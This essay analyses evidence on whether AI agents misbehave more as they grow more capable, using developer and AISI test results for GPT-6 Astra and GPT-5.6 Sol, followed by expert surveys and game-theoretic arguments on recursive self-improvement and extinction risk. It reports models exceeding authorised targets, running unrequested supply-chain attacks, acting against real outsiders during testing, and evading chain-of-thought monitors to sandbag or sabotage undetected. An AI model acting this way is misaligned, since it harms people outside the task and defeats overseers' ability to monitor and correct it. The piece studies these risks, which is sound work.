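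OpenAI's figures show an even larger improvement in staying within limits. Sol went beyond the target it was authorised to attack 48% of the time, and Astra never did, according to the figures quoted in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket. The article contrasts this with independent tests, described in Astra's system card, in which the model created fake identities and attempted simulated attacks on people who maintain open-source software.

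AISI reported on 28 September that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. These attacks reach a victim by tampering with software the victim relies on. "GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests" (The Next Web, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra completed an attack that nobody had asked for, on a target outside its task, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. OpenAI's filters against dangerous cyber activity were switched off.

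| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% | OpenAI |
| Flags for more severe misaligned behaviour in simulated coding work | Baseline | About half as many | OpenAI |
| Completed an unrequested attack outside the task, in simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% (pre-release version) | AISI |
| Incriminating information in the chain of thought | Baseline | Less likely to appear | OpenAI |

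Both sets of results could be accurate. A model might learn to respect a boundary that its instructions state clearly and still overstep one that it has to infer. OpenAI may also have trained Astra on situations that resemble its own tests more than AISI's. A measured failure rate of zero also does not rule out occasional failures, since a model that never fails in 100 runs could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3%. In a change to Astra's system card on 9 September, OpenAI cautioned that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. It also raised the problem of evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested and may behave differently as a result.

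The AISI comparison counts completed attacks, so it reflects both a model's willingness to attack and its skill. Suppose that both models start an unrequested attack in 30% of runs, and that Sol finishes about one in five of these attacks while Astra finishes nearly all of them. The completion rates would be close to the ones AISI found, even though both models tried equally often. The rate of attempts would be more informative about whether goals diverge further as capability grows, although the completion rate matters more to anyone who is attacked.

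The last row of the table makes OpenAI's reported drop in flags harder to interpret. Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage without alerting the company's monitors. Fewer flags could therefore mean fewer violations or less visible ones. Concealment alone would explain a drop of half only if the monitors missed half of the cases they used to catch, which seems a lot for a model that wasn't told to hide anything. OpenAI's behaviour tests also examine both what the model does and what it writes. Some real improvement is therefore likely, but its size is uncertain. Chan and colleagues also judge that recent generations have become harder to oversee.

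The next version did not continue the improvement. On 28 September, Reuters reported in "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. This is evidence against assuming that each generation will be better behaved than the last. It also shows that a developer can find such a problem before release and act on it.

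Anthropic's risk rating also rose, from "very low" for Claude Opus 5 to "low" for Claude Opus 5.5. An overall risk rating can rise because a model has become more capable, even if it breaks rules no more often, so the change is weak evidence about the model's goals.

### Other explanations for a change in the rate

When a new model misbehaves more than an old one, the difference may come from how people used or tested it. For example, they may have run it for longer. If an agent has a 1% chance of breaking a rule in each hour of work, it will break one in about half of all 72-hour runs. As developers give agents longer tasks, the share of runs with a violation will rise even if the agents' hourly rate of violations stays the same.

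Harder tasks have a similar effect. An older model may give up on a problem before it has any reason to cheat, and a strong model has no reason to cheat on an easy problem. A fair comparison needs tasks that are equally difficult for each model, but giving the stronger model harder tasks means the two no longer take the same test. The ExploitGym agents faced the extreme case, because some of their tasks could not be solved honestly.

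What an agent can access also matters. In a separate incident on 28 July, AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models and found that in ten runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Without the number of runs for each model, we cannot tell which was more likely to misbehave.

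AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. OpenAI adds that nobody had told the agents how they could and could not use the internet, and AISI accepts this as a possible cause. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found their behaviour "entirely unsurprising" in these conditions. He is right that the incident is weak evidence of how often customers would see such behaviour. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* notes that neither model is on sale in the configuration AISI used. But the task did not call for attacks on outsiders, and better filters would restrict what the models could do without necessarily changing what they pursued. According to SecurityBrief UK, AISI's explanation is that the agent was persistently pursuing its assigned objective.

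Testers remove safeguards to learn what a model could do if the safeguards failed. The resulting rates are useful for comparing models under the same conditions, but they overstate how often ordinary users will encounter the behaviour. They can also understate the danger from a model that a company uses internally with few restrictions, which is the kind of setting where the Hugging Face attack began.

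Closer scrutiny can raise the number of known cases even if the models do not change. After July, OpenAI searched millions of past runs with better detection methods and found types of misbehaviour it had missed. A company that goes from examining one run in ten to examining all of them will find about ten times as many violations at the same underlying rate. Stricter standards have a similar effect. OpenAI tightened its alignment checks before it assessed GPT-6.1 Astra, and a model with the same faults might have passed a year earlier.

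On 1 October AISI published an update on changes it had made to the security of its evaluations. If fewer agents reach outside targets in future, the reason may be better containment rather than fewer attempts.

Developers also supply much of the evidence about their own products. OpenAI chose which tests to feature in its announcement of Astra, and it could remove non-public information from the METR investigators' account of the July attack. The investigators say they noted every redaction important to their conclusions, and they praise the company's openness. They took no payment, but they acknowledge considering how their wording might affect companies' willingness to invite outsiders in again.

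The agreed scope of that investigation left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Shortly before the investigation began, METR had argued that independent investigators should pursue questions like these after a serious incident. According to The Decoder, they include whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address its causes. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI has given its own answer to the question about training, but checking that answer was not part of the outside investigators' task.

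## What researchers judge, and why they disagree

Tests of existing AI systems cannot settle how fast later ones will improve or what they will pursue, so forecasts also depend on researchers' judgement. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed AI researchers about what they expected from systems that automate AI research (*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). They invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed. Twenty of the 25 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

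According to the paper's abstract, participants most often raised concentrated power and accelerating progress behind closed doors, but the order is different in the detailed counts. In 18 interviews, people worried that automated research would amplify every other risk, and in 17 that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it. Only six raised the concentration of power. Secrecy came up mainly as a prediction, with 17 participants expecting companies or governments to keep more of their best research systems to themselves, partly because selling access would help competitors and use up scarce computing power.

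Misalignment has no category of its own in these results. That doesn't show that participants expected AI goals to match human intent, because the interviewers asked an open question about risks and Field alone sorted the answers into themes. Some participants may have counted misalignment among the risks that automated research would amplify. One nonprofit researcher said, "It just speeds up other threat models."

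Researchers at the leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles. One PhD student argued that it is hard to train a system to have revolutionary ideas because nobody can recognise such an idea before it succeeds. There were exceptions in both groups. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, and one company researcher expected change to be gradual and visible.

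Company researchers said they had seen one objection after another turn out to be wrong. Academics work in a culture that rewards criticism, and one said that anyone who raises the subject there risks looking like "a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics pointed out that companies have investors to impress. Some company researchers also acknowledged that strong believers tend to leave universities for companies, so the split may partly reflect who takes which job rather than what people learn there. The split is also incomplete. The academics Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto joined researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic in writing the September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) notes that they call such an explosion far from certain.

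The interviews also show that people can doubt explosive growth and still worry about automated research. Sixteen of the 25 participants doubted explosive growth on technical grounds, though only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement. Twenty ranked automated research among the most severe risks, so at least 11 must have held both views.

The sample is too small and too selective to show what AI researchers in general believe. It included seven current company researchers and nine academics, five of them PhD students. Field and colleagues found seven participants through their publications on the subject and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. People who found the question uninteresting were probably less likely to agree to an interview. The interviews also took place before the advances and incidents of 2026.

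### Why a working group could not agree on conditions

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a more recent attempt to reach agreement. In October 2026 Vincent Conitzer, an AI researcher and game theorist, attended an event run by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI. His working group had to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. One person declined to take part because he could not imagine any reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions that ranged from fixing security holes in computer systems to deeply understanding how to align advanced AI. Another condition was ensuring that the AI would not take over most of the universe by sending out space probes.

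Conitzer thinks the conditions diverged because the members had different outcomes in mind. He distinguishes three levels, apart from the possibility that the process fizzles out. At the first, AI becomes far better at things it already does, such as hacking and proving theorems, but acts mostly in the digital world. At the second, it runs factories and robots on its own but still reasons in terms people can understand. At the third, it thinks about the world in ways people cannot grasp. Asking people for feedback would then be like asking a dog whether the household should move to Japan or Turkey.

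Better computer security is a sensible condition for someone who expects the first level, but it would do little at the third. Alignment depends on what people intend, so the idea is also harder to apply at the third level. People cannot have detailed intentions about options they cannot conceive of, although they can still intend that an AI leave them alive.

Conitzer knows of no good argument for expecting one level over another. He also doubts that people can avoid the problem by leaving alignment research to AI. If they hand over all of it, their last alignment task is to build the system that takes over the research, and they have to get that right without knowing which outcome to prepare for.

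### How the judged risk changes the choice

Participants at the event also argued about whether the decision to start recursive self-improvement is a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each party does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than if neither had. Conitzer tests this with a game in which two parties, such as companies or countries, each choose whether to start. A party that starts gains a benefit of 1, but each process does expected damage r to both parties, whoever starts it. If neither starts, both get 0.

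Suppose first that the risks add up. If the other party starts, a party gets 1 − 2r by starting too and −r by holding back. If the other party holds back, it gets 1 − r by starting and 0 by holding back. Starting is better by 1 − r in both cases, so a party that cares only about its own result should start whenever r is below 1. But both parties are better off if both start than if neither does only when r is below 1/2. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma when r is between 1/2 and 1.

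The table gives the results for one party at Conitzer's three values and adds a case in which a second process creates no further risk.

| r | Do the risks add up? | Both start | Only this party starts | Only the other starts | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Yes | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | Start, whatever the other does |
| 3/4 | Yes | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | Start, whatever the other does |
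| 3/2 | Yes | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | Hold back, whatever the other does |
| 3/2 | No | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | Do what the other does |

At 1/4, both parties start and both benefit. At 3/4, both start and both lose, so both would gain from a binding agreement. At 3/2, starting is a mistake even for a selfish party, so no agreement is needed. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, takes a position close to the last. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports his view that companies overstate the coordination problem and could stop unilaterally.

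The bottom row fits the argument that a rival will go ahead anyway. Conitzer compares it to two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles, the other loses nothing more by lighting some too, although both would be safer if neither did. He thinks people could end up here by habit, if they had always lit small candles and then only large ones were on sale. The remedy is for each to expect the other to refrain, which should be easier to arrange than cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma because neither gains by breaking the agreement.

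The parties may also disagree about r. Suppose an optimist puts it at 1/4 and a pessimist at 3/2. The optimist starts. The pessimist still holds back if the risks add together, but otherwise it joins in, because by its own estimate joining improves its result from −3/2 to −1/2. In that case, one optimist could be enough to start a race that the pessimist considers disastrous.

The conclusion depends on r, which is the chance of damage multiplied by its size relative to the benefit. If a disaster would be ten times as bad as the benefit is good, r reaches 1 when the chance of disaster is 10%. If it would be a thousand times as bad, r reaches 1 at 0.1%. Conitzer says most people at the event would have put r well above 3/2. Two people could also agree on r for different reasons, if one expects misaligned AI and the other expects a dictator to misuse an obedient system.

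Nobody will face a literal button, but Conitzer suggests that people could make the decision clearer by defining a red line, a limit that would trigger a strong response if a developer crossed it. Field and colleagues' participants were divided about red lines. One of them, a forecasting researcher, warned that a more concrete line is also more "decoupled" from the risk it is meant to capture, which is a common weakness of proxies.

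### Disagreements about speed, divergence and harm

Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* (Singh, 2026) quotes his warning that the industry was "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He said he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence.

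Hubinger's fear depends on both rapid capability gain and the divergence of AI goals from human intent. He would have less reason to be afraid if recursive self-improvement stalled, or if someone found a reliable way to align superintelligence. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also connects the two, by comparing how fast capability and alignment research are moving. According to Singh, he believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

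Paul Christiano's position has changed the most. In 2019 he described how divergent goals could lead to disaster even if AI progressed slowly. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that in September he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. In a November podcast interview, Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. He thought the risk of an AI takeover in that year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. If a takeover would require superintelligence, his full-speed figures imply a more than 30% chance that superintelligence, once built, would take over. Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen.

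Other researchers reject the premise that AI capabilities will grow rapidly. Field and colleagues cite François Chollet, an AI researcher who argues that diminishing returns and other constraints will prevent self-improving systems from rapidly escaping human understanding and control. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, argues that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. Like Drexler, he doubts that AI would have the drives that evolution gave people, such as a desire to dominate. If LeCun is right about language models, today's trends are weak evidence of when an intelligence explosion might happen, but a different kind of AI could still start one.

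Some writers take a position between these. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) accepts that systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine can improve their own ability to make further changes, but does not treat this as proof of self-sustaining acceleration in general intelligence. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander says he doesn't know how fast recursive self-improvement will go and doubts that anyone else does. He writes that it could fizzle out for lack of computing power or "go vertical".

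Divergent goals can be a concern even without rapid capability gain. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk, including AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones. One expert warned that even misalignment well short of catastrophe could cost billions if it affected many agents. Olson reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models did things that outside evaluators would consider problematic, but that most are not known to have caused real-world harm.

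IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the experts in that study most often picked weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) and the centralisation of power (23.5%) among their top three concerns. They estimated that five risks would each still have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 even with cost-effective safeguards. Conflict between AI and human goals was not among the five, though the chance for all 24 risks stayed above 5%. Many of these experts therefore see great danger in what people may do with AI.

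### What the estimates are worth

Many estimates are close to 10%, but they refer to different events and periods, so researchers can appear to agree more than they do. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* quotes Hinton saying that a 10% chance of extinction, potentially within a decade, "doesn't seem unreasonable". Smartmania describes interviews in which Irving gave an estimate of about 50% and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave one of at least 10%. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) covers a survey by the research group AI Impacts that produced a median of 10%.

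| Who | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Ten years | More than 10% |
| Nanda | Human extinction | Not specified | At least 10% |
| Irving | Human extinction | Not specified | About 50% |
| Christiano | AI takeover | One year | Closer to 10% than to 1% |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe loss of human power | Not specified | 10% (median) |

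Hubinger's minimum risk of 10%, spread evenly over a decade, is about 1% a year. Christiano's estimate for the coming year is several times higher.

The survey is the broadest of these sources. AI Impacts emailed researchers who had published at six leading venues, and about 10% replied. The sample probably includes too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less at those venues. Of those who answered the questions about extinction, half put the probability at 10% or more, and about a quarter put it at 25% or more. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported a median of 5% from a survey of 2,778 researchers a year earlier. The average rose much less than the median between the two surveys, from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a fairly small change in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%.

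The answers depend heavily on who is asked. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median answer to a similar question was 50% among people attending an event on the subject at Harvard. Palisade Research, the nonprofit that filmed Irving and Nanda, found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that they are not representative. One of them, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her.

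The wording of a question can matter just as much. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. Asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation, they gave 2098. Machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain as a considered opinion. Experts also disagree about clearly defined achievements. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports on a 2025 survey about whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous math problems, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81%, and another quarter at 30%.

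Some forecasts of the speed of AI progress have been checked, though only over short periods. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. The general public and forecasters with excellent records in geopolitics underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, checked their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as they had predicted. They later raised this estimate to about 75%.

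This is a reason to take company researchers seriously when they predict what the next models will be able to do. It is a much weaker reason to trust their estimates of extinction risk, because someone can be good at extrapolating test scores without having special insight into what a superintelligence would want. We also can't identify the good forecasters by waiting. Suppose the risk of extinction over the next decade is equally likely to be 10% or 1%. If the decade passes safely, the probability that the risk was 10% falls only from 50% to about 48%.

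Expert opinion on the risk of extinction from AI is most useful for the reasons behind it, which other people can examine. Company researchers may also have seen unreleased systems, in which case their testimony is also evidence. But if a hundred researchers estimate a 10% chance of extinction because they have all read the same arguments, their agreement adds little to those arguments.

Researchers could build a better track record on divergence by predicting, before a developer tests a new model, how often it will cheat or exceed its authorised limits, and whether it will do so more often than the previous model. Within a few years, the results would show whether people who expect goals to diverge as capability grows make better predictions than those who don't.
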